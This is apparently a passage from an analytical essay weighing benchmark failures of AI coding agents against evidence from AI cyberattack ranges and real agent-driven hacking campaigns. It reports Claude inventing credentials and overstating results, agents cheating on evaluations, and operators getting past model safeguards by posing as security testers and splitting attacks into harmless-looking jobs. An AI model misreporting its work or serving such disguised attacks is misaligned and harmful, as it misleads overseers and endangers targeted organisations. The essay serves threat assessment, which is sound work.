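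Yen, Mani and colleagues (2026) tested this difference in 30 models with *LEAPS*, a benchmark with inputs from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, were close to perfect at finding a stated fact even in the longest inputs. They did much worse at *state tracking*, working out the current state of something after a series of changes. In one test, the model sees some code and a long list of edits, and has to write out a few lines of the final version. In simpler tests with shuffled cups or piles of coins, leading models at 512,000 tokens often did no better than crude guessing strategies.

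Length alone may not explain the results, because a longer input in these tests also contains more changes, and missing one can make the answer wrong. Yen and colleagues also told the models not to solve the state-tracking problems with code. A coding agent rarely needs to reconstruct a file from its edits, because it can open the file. The results matter more for information that isn't stored anywhere, such as which explanations for a bug the agent has already ruled out.

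In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tried to separate the effect of the number of operations from the effect of context length. Each doubling of the number of operations cut the odds of success by about 36% with the full history and about 50% with a shortened history. Mittal concludes that agents fail because of the number of steps, not the length of the context. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that removing needed information does harm. It used artificial tasks of at most 32 operations and older models such as GPT-4o mini, so it is weak evidence about how agents perform with a context of half a million tokens.

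In the experiments above, shortening the history usually changed results by a few points in either direction. On Terminal-Bench, GLM 5.1 solved 49.8% of the tasks with its full window and 54.3% with 16,000 tokens, a gain not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Any harm from full windows is therefore probably small on ordinary software tasks of this length. It could be larger at several hundred thousand tokens, but most of these runs were too short to show it.

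### Campaigns of days or weeks

Whether the context window limits a run depends on how fast its history grows, which varies greatly between models. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) reports tests without compaction in which Claude Opus 4.8 hit its one-million-token limit in 153 of 200 runs because it reasoned at much greater length than the other models. Claude Opus 5 hit the limit in 6 of 500 runs.

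On Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, the average history grew by very roughly 80,000 tokens in 90 minutes. The smallest window among SWE-Marathon's models is 197,000 tokens, so most of Li and colleagues' runs reached the 90-minute time limit well before filling a window. An agent would fill a one-million-token window in about 18 hours at the same rate, or in a little over three hours if it made one call a minute and each call added 5,000 tokens. At these rates, an agent working nonstop for a week would need to compact its history about 9 to 50 times.

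Compacting even sooner would save money. At the faster rate, resending the complete history for a week would take about 254 billion tokens in total, if a model with a large enough window existed. Restarting from a short summary every million tokens would reduce this to about 5 billion.

Repeatedly summarizing an agent's context can lose important facts. If each summary had a 95% chance of keeping a particular fact, the fact would survive 9 summaries 63% of the time and 50 summaries 8% of the time. Storing the fact in a separate file avoids this risk as long as the harness or the agent keeps reading the file. A larger window doesn't solve the problem. Chen and colleagues point out in their survey of agents that a system can have a very large window and no long-term memory if each session starts from nothing.

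The contents of a file needn't survive, because the agent can read it again. A list of what must survive would include:

- the goal, and any limits the user has set
- what is finished, and how the agent checked it
- what the agent tried without success, and why it failed
- decisions that later work depends on, with the reasons for them
- anything that the agent can't look up again, or only at a high cost.

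An attack agent has to write down more than a coding agent does, because the network it works in isn't stored on its own disk. It can often repeat a scan if it loses the result, but each repetition gives defenders another chance to notice the agent. The notes it needs still fill only a few pages, which take up very little of a modern context window.

The longest runs in Nguyen and colleagues' experiments suggest that agents can keep making progress through many compactions. A run of more than a million tokens with a context limit of 128,000 needs about eight compactions, close to the lower estimate for a week of work, and the programs were still getting faster between the 200th and 400th turns. But forgetting earlier steps does less harm in this kind of work than in most, because the best version so far is always on disk and the agent can measure the program's speed at any time.

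## Attack agents tested on simulated networks and real software

The most direct test of whether an agent can complete a long break-in is to let it attempt one on a simulated network, called a *cyber range*. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, published results for seven models on two ranges in early 2026 and has built harder ranges since. By December, two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest range in every run they completed. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, solved only 6.9% of the tasks in Multi-step SWE and failed at most of a large set of attacks on real products.

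### How an attack test differs from SWE-bench

An attack agent gets a starting point and an objective, such as administrative control of a particular system, and may take any route to it. A patch fails SWE-bench if it breaks an existing feature, but an attack agent on a cyber range is judged only on whether it reaches the objective. It can also usually tell when it has succeeded, whereas agents on Multi-step SWE often could not.

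Some ranges have a planted route, a series of weaknesses that the designers left for the agent to find. Each stage of the route is a step, so testers can count how many steps an agent completed as well as check whether it reached the end. Other tests have no planted route, so nobody knows in advance whether a solution exists. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, describes one of these tests, FrontierCyber, in which the company sets agents objectives on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware.

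| | SWE-bench Verified | The Last Ones | Zero Energy | FrontierCyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Resolve an issue | Take over a small company's network | Control the research part of a hardened network | Reach a stated objective on a real product |
| Known solution | Reference patch | Planted route of 32 steps | None | None planted |
| Success means | All listed tests pass | All steps completed | Objective reached | Objective reached |
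| Number of tasks | 500 | 1 | 1 | 226 |
| Defences | None | Weak | Automated, with no human defenders | The product's own |

The budgets are also much larger. An attempt on The Last Ones could use up to 100 million tokens, about 13 times as many as the median run on SWE-Marathon used, although both figures count text again each time it is resent.

Cheating is harder to define in these tests, because an attack agent is supposed to get around restrictions. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported finding cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. Getting through the simulated company's defences by an unintended route is a fair success, but a route that exists only because of a fault in the test equipment is weaker evidence about real companies, even if the agent needed skill to find it.

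### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs* reports that a human professional needs about 20 hours to complete the attack's 32 steps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

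*Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview reached the end in 6 of 10 attempts. It reports 3 out of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but gentic.news had earlier reported 2 out of 10. The discrepancy hardly matters, because ten runs are too few to separate models this close together. Even the rise from three successes to six could be luck, since two equally good models would differ by at least three successes, in either direction, about a quarter of the time.

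These results allow a rough check on the compounding argument. If the risk of failure were the same at every step, a 30% chance of completing 32 steps would mean a 3.7% risk at each one, and a 60% chance would mean 1.6%. Cutting the risk per step by about two percentage points would therefore double the number of complete break-ins. But the failed runs don't fit a constant risk very well. Given the overall average of 22 steps, the seven runs in which Mythos Preview failed must have averaged almost 18, whereas a constant risk predicts about 12. The agent seems to have completed the early stages easily and then got stuck at a few hard ones, although seven runs are weak evidence for that.

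The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, which runs machinery in a plant. It has only seven steps, but the newer Mythos was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If the risk were the same at every step, that success rate would mean a 16% chance of failure per step, ten times the newer Mythos's figure on The Last Ones. As on Multi-step SWE, the number of steps is a poor guide to how hard the whole task is.

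Scores on isolated puzzles were also a poor predictor of how agents performed on these chains. The institute also uses capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent has to extract a hidden piece of text from a vulnerable system. GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% on the expert-level tasks and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. If every step on The Last Ones had been as hard as one of those tasks, and Mythos Preview had one try at each, it would have completed all 32 steps about once in 170,000 attempts. Most of the steps must be far easier than an expert-level task, or the agents must recover from most of their failures.

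Both ranges were also easier than many real networks. Blockport quotes the institute's conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once it had access to the network. This did not establish whether a model could get through a network on its own if the owner had tried to secure it.

### Zero Energy

The institute spent five months building Zero Energy, a cyber range that simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), the US security firm SpecterOps helped to build it and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. The network has separate corporate, management and research domains. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal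 traffic, and software on the machines that monitors for malicious activity. The designers did not deliberately include a route for attackers to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that they predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

Each agent started on a machine connected to the network but had no login for the network. Its objective was to gain administrative control of the research domain's Windows systems and prove it by recovering the scrambled form of the administrator's password. It got no other guidance.

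AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run short. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Many headlines compared those five hours with the five months the institute had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that this compares the time to build a test with the time to pass it. A useful comparison would use the time a human team takes to break in.

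Twelve successes in a row show that GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't get through this long attack only by luck. If it succeeded half the time, it would have about a 1 in 4,000 chance of succeeding in all 12 runs. But the streak doesn't establish near-perfect reliability, even on this one network, because an agent that failed 22% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12.

The institute also reported that the two Astra models carried out what it called original and experimental security research, which it had not seen agents do on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, tested them and built or repaired their own tools. Because there were no planted weaknesses to find, an agent that could only apply standard methods would probably have made no progress, which may be what happened to GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute notes, however, that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more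 tokens or different prompts.

### What Zero Energy left out

The most serious flaw in the test was a misconfigured router, which let the agents reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the machines that face the outside world. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the institute as calling this "a position of assumed compromise", meaning that the intruder already has a foothold. The 12 successes therefore show how reliably GPT-6.2 Astra can take over a network from a foothold. In an attack from outside, the agent would also have to break in, and the test didn't measure how often it could. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and attacks from a foothold separately.

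The network's protective software ran automatically, but there was also no security team to investigate its alerts, disconnect a machine or reset a password. The median run lasted 15.4 hours, which would have given such a team time to notice something. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC's Peter Haigh says the results are no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

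Several other conditions made the task easier. The institute had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it didn't work well on the simulated machines, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use. This affects who could repeat the result with the public product, but it doesn't make the result a worse measure of what the model can do. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the institute tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November.

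The network was small, which could have helped or hurt the agents. It had no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that companies accumulate. An intruder in a real company has more to search through but also more weak points to choose from, including the staff.

Having no internet access or human adviser held the agents back, and the institute thinks a better harness or a larger budget could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes the institute's advice to read them as "a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair for this range, but it doesn't extend to a monitored network or an attack from outside, where the models could do worse.

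### Attacks on real software and hardware

Irregular's tests cover many more targets. In FrontierCyber, an agent may have to discover a *zero-day*, a flaw that the product's maker doesn't know about, or exploit a known flaw in a realistic configuration. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges (38%), up from 34 (15%) for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
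| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Irregular's difficulty labels are predictions, and they were poor ones for these models. Sol did about equally well on the first three levels, and Astra solved a larger share of the hard challenges than of the medium ones. Only the elite level was clearly harder. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that this level has seven challenges. If they had been no harder than the "hard" challenges, Astra would have had only about a 3% chance of failing all seven.

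The successes included finding new flaws in widely used products. GPT-6 Astra found a way to run its own code on servers running a popular open-source database, including the latest release at the time. It also found a flaw in a common web browser, but Irregular had turned off the browser's content sandbox, a layer of isolation. An attacker would need a second flaw to get the same result on an ordinary computer. A third flaw, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the makers. It concluded that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but its abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

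Irregular ran two other sets of tests. CyScenarioBench has ten long scenarios in which the agent has to plan an operation, carry it out and recover from setbacks. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once, so it succeeded about 66% of the time on those nine. An operator who could retry after a failure would therefore succeed much more often than 59% of the time.

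The other set consists of 22 short, well-defined challenges, and it includes the most direct evidence on avoiding detection.

| Type of challenge | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Evasion | 51% | 52% |

The evasion score hardly improved from one model to the next, while the other two scores reached the maximum. The evasion score must be based on only a few tasks, since there were just 22 challenges in total, and it predates GPT-6.2 Astra. But it measures a skill that Zero Energy barely tested, and it gives some reason to expect that a human security team would have made a difference there.

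### How 100% and 38% can both be right

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 completed runs on Zero Energy and solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) on FrontierCyber. If it had a 38% chance on every target, it would succeed in 11 runs in a row about once in 40,000 tries, so its chances must vary a great deal from target to target.

Repeated tests on a single network, such as Zero Energy, can't show that variation. They measure how consistently the agent repeats a result, while a set of 226 targets mostly measures how many kinds of target the agent can handle. An agent can succeed almost every time on each target within its ability and still fail on most targets, like the specialist that always solved the same five tasks out of ten. Suppose GPT-6 Astra could reliably take over one in three hardened networks and never the other two. If testers each built one such network, a third of them would see it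 succeed in every run and the rest would see it fail in every run.

The same reasoning explains how a perfect score could follow so soon after a zero. On a single network, one obstacle that a model can't get past is enough to make every run fail. Once a later model consistently gets past it, nearly every run may succeed. FrontierCyber averages over many obstacles, and the score there rose from 15% with Sol to 38% with Astra.

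The two tests also differ in how much choice the agent has. A FrontierCyber challenge names the product and the objective, and if the agent can't find a flaw in that product, it fails. On a network the agent can look for another machine, account or service. If each stage of a break-in offers m independent routes that each work with chance q, and there are n stages, then

chance of success = (1 − (1 − q)ᵐ)ⁿ

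If an attack has five stages and each route through a stage works 40% of the time, an agent with one route per stage completes the attack about 1% of the time. With six routes per stage, it succeeds 79% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because an agent that lacks the skill for one route will often lack it for the next. Still, having several routes is a large part of why a chain of stages in a network needn't behave like a chain of software requests, each of which has to be met as written.

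The targets also differed in how well they were protected. FrontierCyber uses current products, while Zero Energy had older updates, one protective feature switched off and the setup error. Nobody has measured how much of the difference in scores these conditions explain. GPT-6 Astra also got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, which is another reason not to treat a perfect score on any one attack test as a general success rate.

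### Time horizons for attack tasks

The AI Security Institute also estimates time horizons for a collection of narrow security tasks. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete at a set success rate. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that success on apprentice-level security tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025, when a model first completed an expert-level task.

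In November 2025 the institute estimated that the horizon for these tasks was doubling about every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had reportedly fallen to 4.7 months, close to the doubling time METR estimated for software tasks.

| Estimate | Doubling time | Growth over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Attack tasks, November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| Attack tasks, February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
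| METR's software tasks, since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9 times |

A change that large within three months partly reflects how sensitive these estimates are to the latest few models. At the older rate, the horizon should have grown by about 30% in that time, which the choice of models or tasks could easily hide. In May 2026, however, shortly after testing Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the institute reported that recent models had exceeded its previous trends.

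A low token limit shortens these measured horizons, because an agent that is still making progress when its tokens run out counts as a failure, and long tasks need the most tokens. The effect is largest for the strongest models, which could have made use of more tokens, so progress looks slower than it is. In mid-2026 the institute reported that raising the limits changed the measured ability of agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and the apparent speed of progress.

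Zero Energy's figures show how much a token limit can affect results. Half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used 73.1 million tokens or more, so a limit of 50 million would have turned at least six of its 12 successes into failures, unless the agent had adapted by using fewer tokens. Judging by the median cost per token, the $50 run probably used about 22 million. A tester with a limit of 20 million might therefore have seen no successes and concluded that the model couldn't do the task. Earlier scores of zero on attack tests, including Sol's, may also reflect the token limit rather than what the model could do.

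A model's software horizon may be a fair guide to its attack horizon. METR estimates that Mythos Preview has a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours on METR's tasks. With a typical slope, that would mean a 44% chance of success on a task that takes a person 20 hours. On The Last Ones, which would take a person about 20 hours, the two versions of the model succeeded 30% and 60% of the time. Results from one range can't confirm the match, and METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

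Zero Energy is not on this scale yet. Thesis9 reports that the institute considers it significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't say precisely by how much. The institute has raised its forecasts repeatedly during 2026. To extend the trend to the Astra models, it would need to know how long tasks of this kind take people, and it would need tasks hard enough that the models sometimes fail.

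## Whether benchmark failures show that the threat is small

GPT-6 Astra fails more than nine out of ten of the chained software tasks in Multi-step SWE, yet it took over a hardened simulated network in every run it completed. Anyone who infers from software failures that attack agents are a minor threat has to explain why the software result should count for more than the attack result. The inference runs as follows:

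1. Serious attacks are long, new to the agent and made up of many steps.
2. Agents are unreliable on software tasks of that kind.
3. This unreliability carries over from software tasks to attacks.
4. An attacker needs a reliable agent.
5. Autonomous attack agents therefore pose a limited threat.

Jiwon Lim comes close to this argument in *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, a commentary published by the think tank CSIS after Claude Mythos was announced in April 2026. Lim calls autonomous AI attacks "largely aspirational" because AI-written attack code often contains serious errors that less skilled criminals can't recognise, and because people still direct the operations and check the results. In a news report on the AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview, Quinn wrote that the model did well on isolated tasks but had trouble with complex attack chains, and thought it was still unclear whether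 the model was a fundamental threat.

Both writers reason from incidents and attack tests, not from software benchmarks. An argument from software benchmarks also needs premise 3, which could be false. Lim's conclusion is also narrower than it may sound, because Lim thinks AI already makes familiar attacks faster, cheaper and available to more people, and regards that as the urgent problem.

### What attackers have done with agents

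The best first-hand evidence for the argument is in Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In September 2025 the company detected what it believes is a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to target about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. It estimates from the speed, volume and pattern of requests that Claude did roughly 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

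The operators entered a target and told Claude they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their harness split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or trying a password, that looked harmless on their own. A person had to approve the move from scanning to attacking, the use of stolen passwords inside the network, and the final choice of what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, building an attack and using it, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the work.

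The context window did not limit the attacks, because the harness tracked the state of each one across sessions and Claude wrote files listing the services it had found, the passwords it had collected and its progress. An operation could resume days later, or pass to another operator, without anyone having to reconstruct what had happened.

Claude invented findings and often overstated its results. It claimed to have passwords that did not work, and it presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it reported, and Anthropic concluded that these errors were still an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

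Several larger campaigns followed in autumn 2026. Most of the well-documented ones used ARTEX, a free harness for penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). According to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), an anonymous developer published it in July. The operator sets a goal, and agents plan and carry out the steps.

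On 17 October, an espionage group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda began using ARTEX. Over 11 days, the group attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms providers and US defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). The agents recorded what they learned in a shared store and tried another route when one failed. Transcripts show that a human operator stepped in at decision points.

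CrowdStrike's report confirms activity after a break-in at nine of these organisations. The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) gives a figure of about 140, which CrowdStrike provided to the news site CyberScoop. That figure includes targets where CrowdStrike has only moderate confidence that the attack worked. The success rate could therefore be anywhere from 4.5% to 70%.

In another case, CrowdStrike traced a series of thefts from South Korean financial firms to a single suspected attacker, who used ARTEX and Claude Code. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks*, two of the banks reported breaches affecting 25,000 and 40,000 people.

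The campaign with the largest numbers is harder to interpret. Microsoft found that a group it calls Storm-0940 had obtained credentials belonging to cloud applications from ConnectWise, which makes software for managing other companies' computer systems. The group used them to try to sign in to more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the security firm Huntress saw attempts at almost 1,000 customers, of which more than 300 succeeded. Nobody has explained how the group stole the credentials. Huntress noticed that the sign-ins were in sorted order by customer, as they would be with an ordinary script, so AI may have had little to do with much of this success.

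All these accounts come from companies that sell AI or security products and see only part of each campaign. But government agencies describe the same trend. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has responded to "numerous incidents" involving such tools at federal agencies, local governments and critical infrastructure, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026).

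### Whether serious attacks are long and new

The premise fits attacks on well-defended targets. An intruder has to get in, gain more privileges, move between machines, find the right data and take it out. If the target has few ordinary weaknesses, this may require a flaw nobody else knows about. GPT-6 Astra failed all seven of the hardest challenges in Irregular's tests of real products, so a leading agent still can't break into some targets of this kind.

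But an attack can do serious harm without any new technique. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* reports the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) finding that attackers mostly use such tools to exploit easy weaknesses, such as leaked or default passwords and badly configured systems. The agency's annual report, covered in ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, traces 88% of incidents at large organisations to four familiar routes: flaws in public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts and flaws in remote-access services.

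Some of these attacks are also very short. In one case Microsoft described, an agent searched the code host GitHub for secret keys left there by mistake, and took data from a company's online vault five minutes later. Others have several steps, all well known. Vapor Panda's agents combined two common kinds of flaw to get into a pharmaceutical company's cloud systems, then worked their way up to an administrator account. At a Greek government body, the operator supplied authentication keys from a 2022 file, which still worked because nobody had changed them.

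These are weak targets, and a power grid or a central bank is better protected, which limits what the campaigns show. But a well-protected organisation may still depend on a poorly protected supplier. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI warns that ARTEX can map the links between organisations and use a weaker organisation to reach a more valuable one.

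Agents may also change which organisations are worth attacking. Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable victims and left the rest to crude automated scans. An agent is cheap enough to run on a small company's custom applications, forgotten web addresses and old code. These codebases are new to the agent, but that no longer protects them if their weaknesses are ordinary.

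### Whether software failures carry over to attacks

Whether agents appear unreliable on long software tasks depends on how testers grade them. Claude Opus 5.5 did far better on SWE-Marathon, where it could repair its mistakes until the end, than on Multi-step SWE. Most attacks are closer to SWE-Marathon in this respect, because an intruder whose login fails can still find another way in if nobody noticed the attempt.

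Attack agents probably share some of the faults seen on software tasks, because they use the same models as coding agents and many of the same skills, such as reading code, running commands and working out why something failed. The passwords that Claude invented in 2025, for example, resemble the false reports of completion on software tasks. Staff still had to check the results when the UK government used newer models to look for flaws in its own public code. The government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations for £13,000 in model fees, but agents produced candidate findings far faster than people could validate them.

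The main objection to inferring a small threat from benchmark failures is that attackers usually get better feedback than coding agents. The tests a coding agent writes can contain the same mistakes as its code, but an intruder can often tell from the target's response whether a step worked.

| What the attack agent needs to know | How it can find out |
|---|---|
| Does a stolen password work? | The system accepts or refuses the login |
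| Did the attack code run? | The target contacts a server that the attacker controls |
| Does the account have administrator rights? | A restricted command succeeds or fails |
| Is the stolen information valuable? | Somebody has to judge it |
| Have the defenders noticed? | There may be no sign until they act |

An invented password therefore does little to slow an attack, because the harness can try it and discard it without asking a person. The attackers who used Claude in 2025 already used the method in the table's second row to confirm that their attack code worked. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a flaw, so a working exploit shows that the flaw is real. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) suggests that Mythos Preview raises fewer false alarms about flaws partly because it is so good at writing exploits.

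Defenders can make this feedback misleading, though. The NCSC recommends planting fake credentials and other tripwires where no legitimate user would go. A decoy looks like progress to the agent, but it alerts the defenders and wastes the agent's time. Current attack tools are especially likely to fall for decoys because they interact with almost everything they find. The agent also gets little feedback on the last question in the table, and GPT-6 Astra scored only 52% on Irregular's evasion challenges.

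Some software scores track attack ability poorly, as a comparison of two OpenAI models shows. All the figures come from OpenAI, which ran the two exploit tests without the safeguards it applies in public use.

| Test | What the agent does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE v1.1 | Changes real software | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1, main set | Writes code that maintainers would accept | 47.5% | 53.3% |
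| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Completes command-line tasks | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| ExploitGym | Turns known flaws into working attacks | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, June to August 2026 | The same, with recent flaws | 5.5% | 39.0% |
| SRE-Bench | Works out how a program functions without its source code | 55.9% | 88.0% |

The models scored almost the same on DeepSWE, while the score on recent flaws rose sevenfold and Zero Energy went from no successes to 11 out of 11. Terminal-Bench scores rose along with those on the attack tests, so the two kinds of ability are related to some degree. But this general link isn't enough to infer an attack success rate from a software benchmark score.

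The choice of model in the South Korean thefts is even harder to reconcile with premise 3. The attacker's copy of ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which did poorly on both Multi-step SWE and ExpertCrowd-SWE. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*, the FBI found that attackers mostly run ARTEX on DeepSeek's Flash models because of their balance of ability, low price and willingness to carry out what looks like a penetration test. The attackers mostly chose these models even though they could have paid for more reliable ones.

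### Whether an attacker needs reliability

Defenders who notice a failed attempt can reset passwords, disconnect machines and fix the flaw, and the attacker may lose months of preparation. A spy who wants to read a ministry's email for a year has failed if the ministry finds out in the first week, even if the break-in worked. Premise 4 looks sound for such an attacker.

Other attackers can simply try again. A simple model shows how much this helps. Suppose each attempt succeeds with chance p, and each failed attempt has a chance d of ending the campaign because defenders detect and stop it. Let S be the chance that the attacker eventually succeeds. Either the first attempt works, or it fails without ending the campaign and the attacker is back at the start:

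S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

Solving for S gives

S = p / (p + d(1 − p))

| Chance of success per attempt (p) | d = 1% | d = 5% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 17% | 2% |
| 10% | 92% | 69% | 18% |
| 50% | 99% | 95% | 67% |

An agent that fails nine times out of ten will eventually break in 69% of the time if each failure has a 5% chance of ending the campaign, and 18% of the time if that chance is 50%. The odds of eventual success equal the odds of success on one attempt divided by the chance that a failure ends the campaign, so halving that chance helps the attacker as much as doubling the odds on each attempt. An unreliable agent can therefore succeed more often than a reliable one if defenders are much less likely to detect it.

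The model makes four assumptions:

- Attempts are independent, and each has the same chance of success.
- Every failure carries the same risk of ending the campaign.
- The attacker can afford to continue until the campaign succeeds or defenders stop it.
- Detection after a successful attempt comes too late to matter.

The assumption that attempts are independent is the most doubtful of these. On SRE-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If its attempts had been independent, with the same chance of success on every task, it would have solved 96% within four. An agent's chances may vary just as much between attack targets. Suppose each attempt has a 20% chance of success against half of all targets and no chance against the other half. The average chance per attempt is still 10%, but with d at 5%, the agent eventually breaks into 42% of targets instead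 of 69%.

Storm-0940's attempts to guess passwords are an extreme example. Between 10 and 14 October, the group's systems tried more than 151,000 times to log in to 327 accounts at eight organisations, and every attempt failed. Automatic lockouts stopped almost 98% of them. The group got into other organisations using stolen application credentials. Persistence helps much more when an agent can change its approach, as Vapor Panda's agents did, and the chance of success may then even rise from one attempt to the next.

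An attacker who doesn't care who the victim is doesn't need retries. If an agent has a 1% chance against each of 200 unrelated organisations and tries each once, it has an 87% chance of breaking into at least one. Microsoft's account of Storm-0940 fits this pattern. The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* quotes Microsoft as saying that most of the targeting "wasn't successful", but that the group still gained lasting privileged access at many organisations.

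The cost of these attempts limits attackers less than one might expect. CrowdStrike estimates that the planning agents in one Vapor Panda intrusion used about 1.4 billion input tokens, roughly 19 times as many as GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. But the group ran ARTEX mainly on an inexpensive model. Amazon found another group that used stolen AI service keys to run agents that searched for more keys, so the victims paid for the failures.

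The value of d depends on whether defenders act in time, which is harder than noticing an attack. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of requests stand out in a system's records. The NCSC says tools of this kind give up stealth for speed, and warns that later ones may be quieter. Roth points out that an alert can arrive within seconds, while the decision to shut down an important system can take an hour. An alert alone would not have stopped the theft that took five minutes.

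Slower attacks give defenders a better chance to respond. The security company Kaspersky described a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America that used a similar tool, CyberStrikeAI. People broke in by hand, and after they installed the agent, it took three to four days to gain control of the main administrator accounts. A security team that was watching would have had time to act.

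The company that provides the model can also detect an attack and end every campaign at once. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them during its ten-day investigation in 2025, which affected the attacks on all 30 or so targets. The formula treats each target separately, so it omits this risk. The risk disappears if the attacker runs a downloaded model on private machines.

Human help makes reliability even less important. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group says in iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* that there is no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. Fully autonomous agents may therefore have posed only a limited threat so far, but this is less reassuring than it sounds, because an operator who reviews an agent's work for ten minutes every few hours can supervise many attacks at once. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers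 told CyberScoop that a person at a keyboard typically issues up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500.

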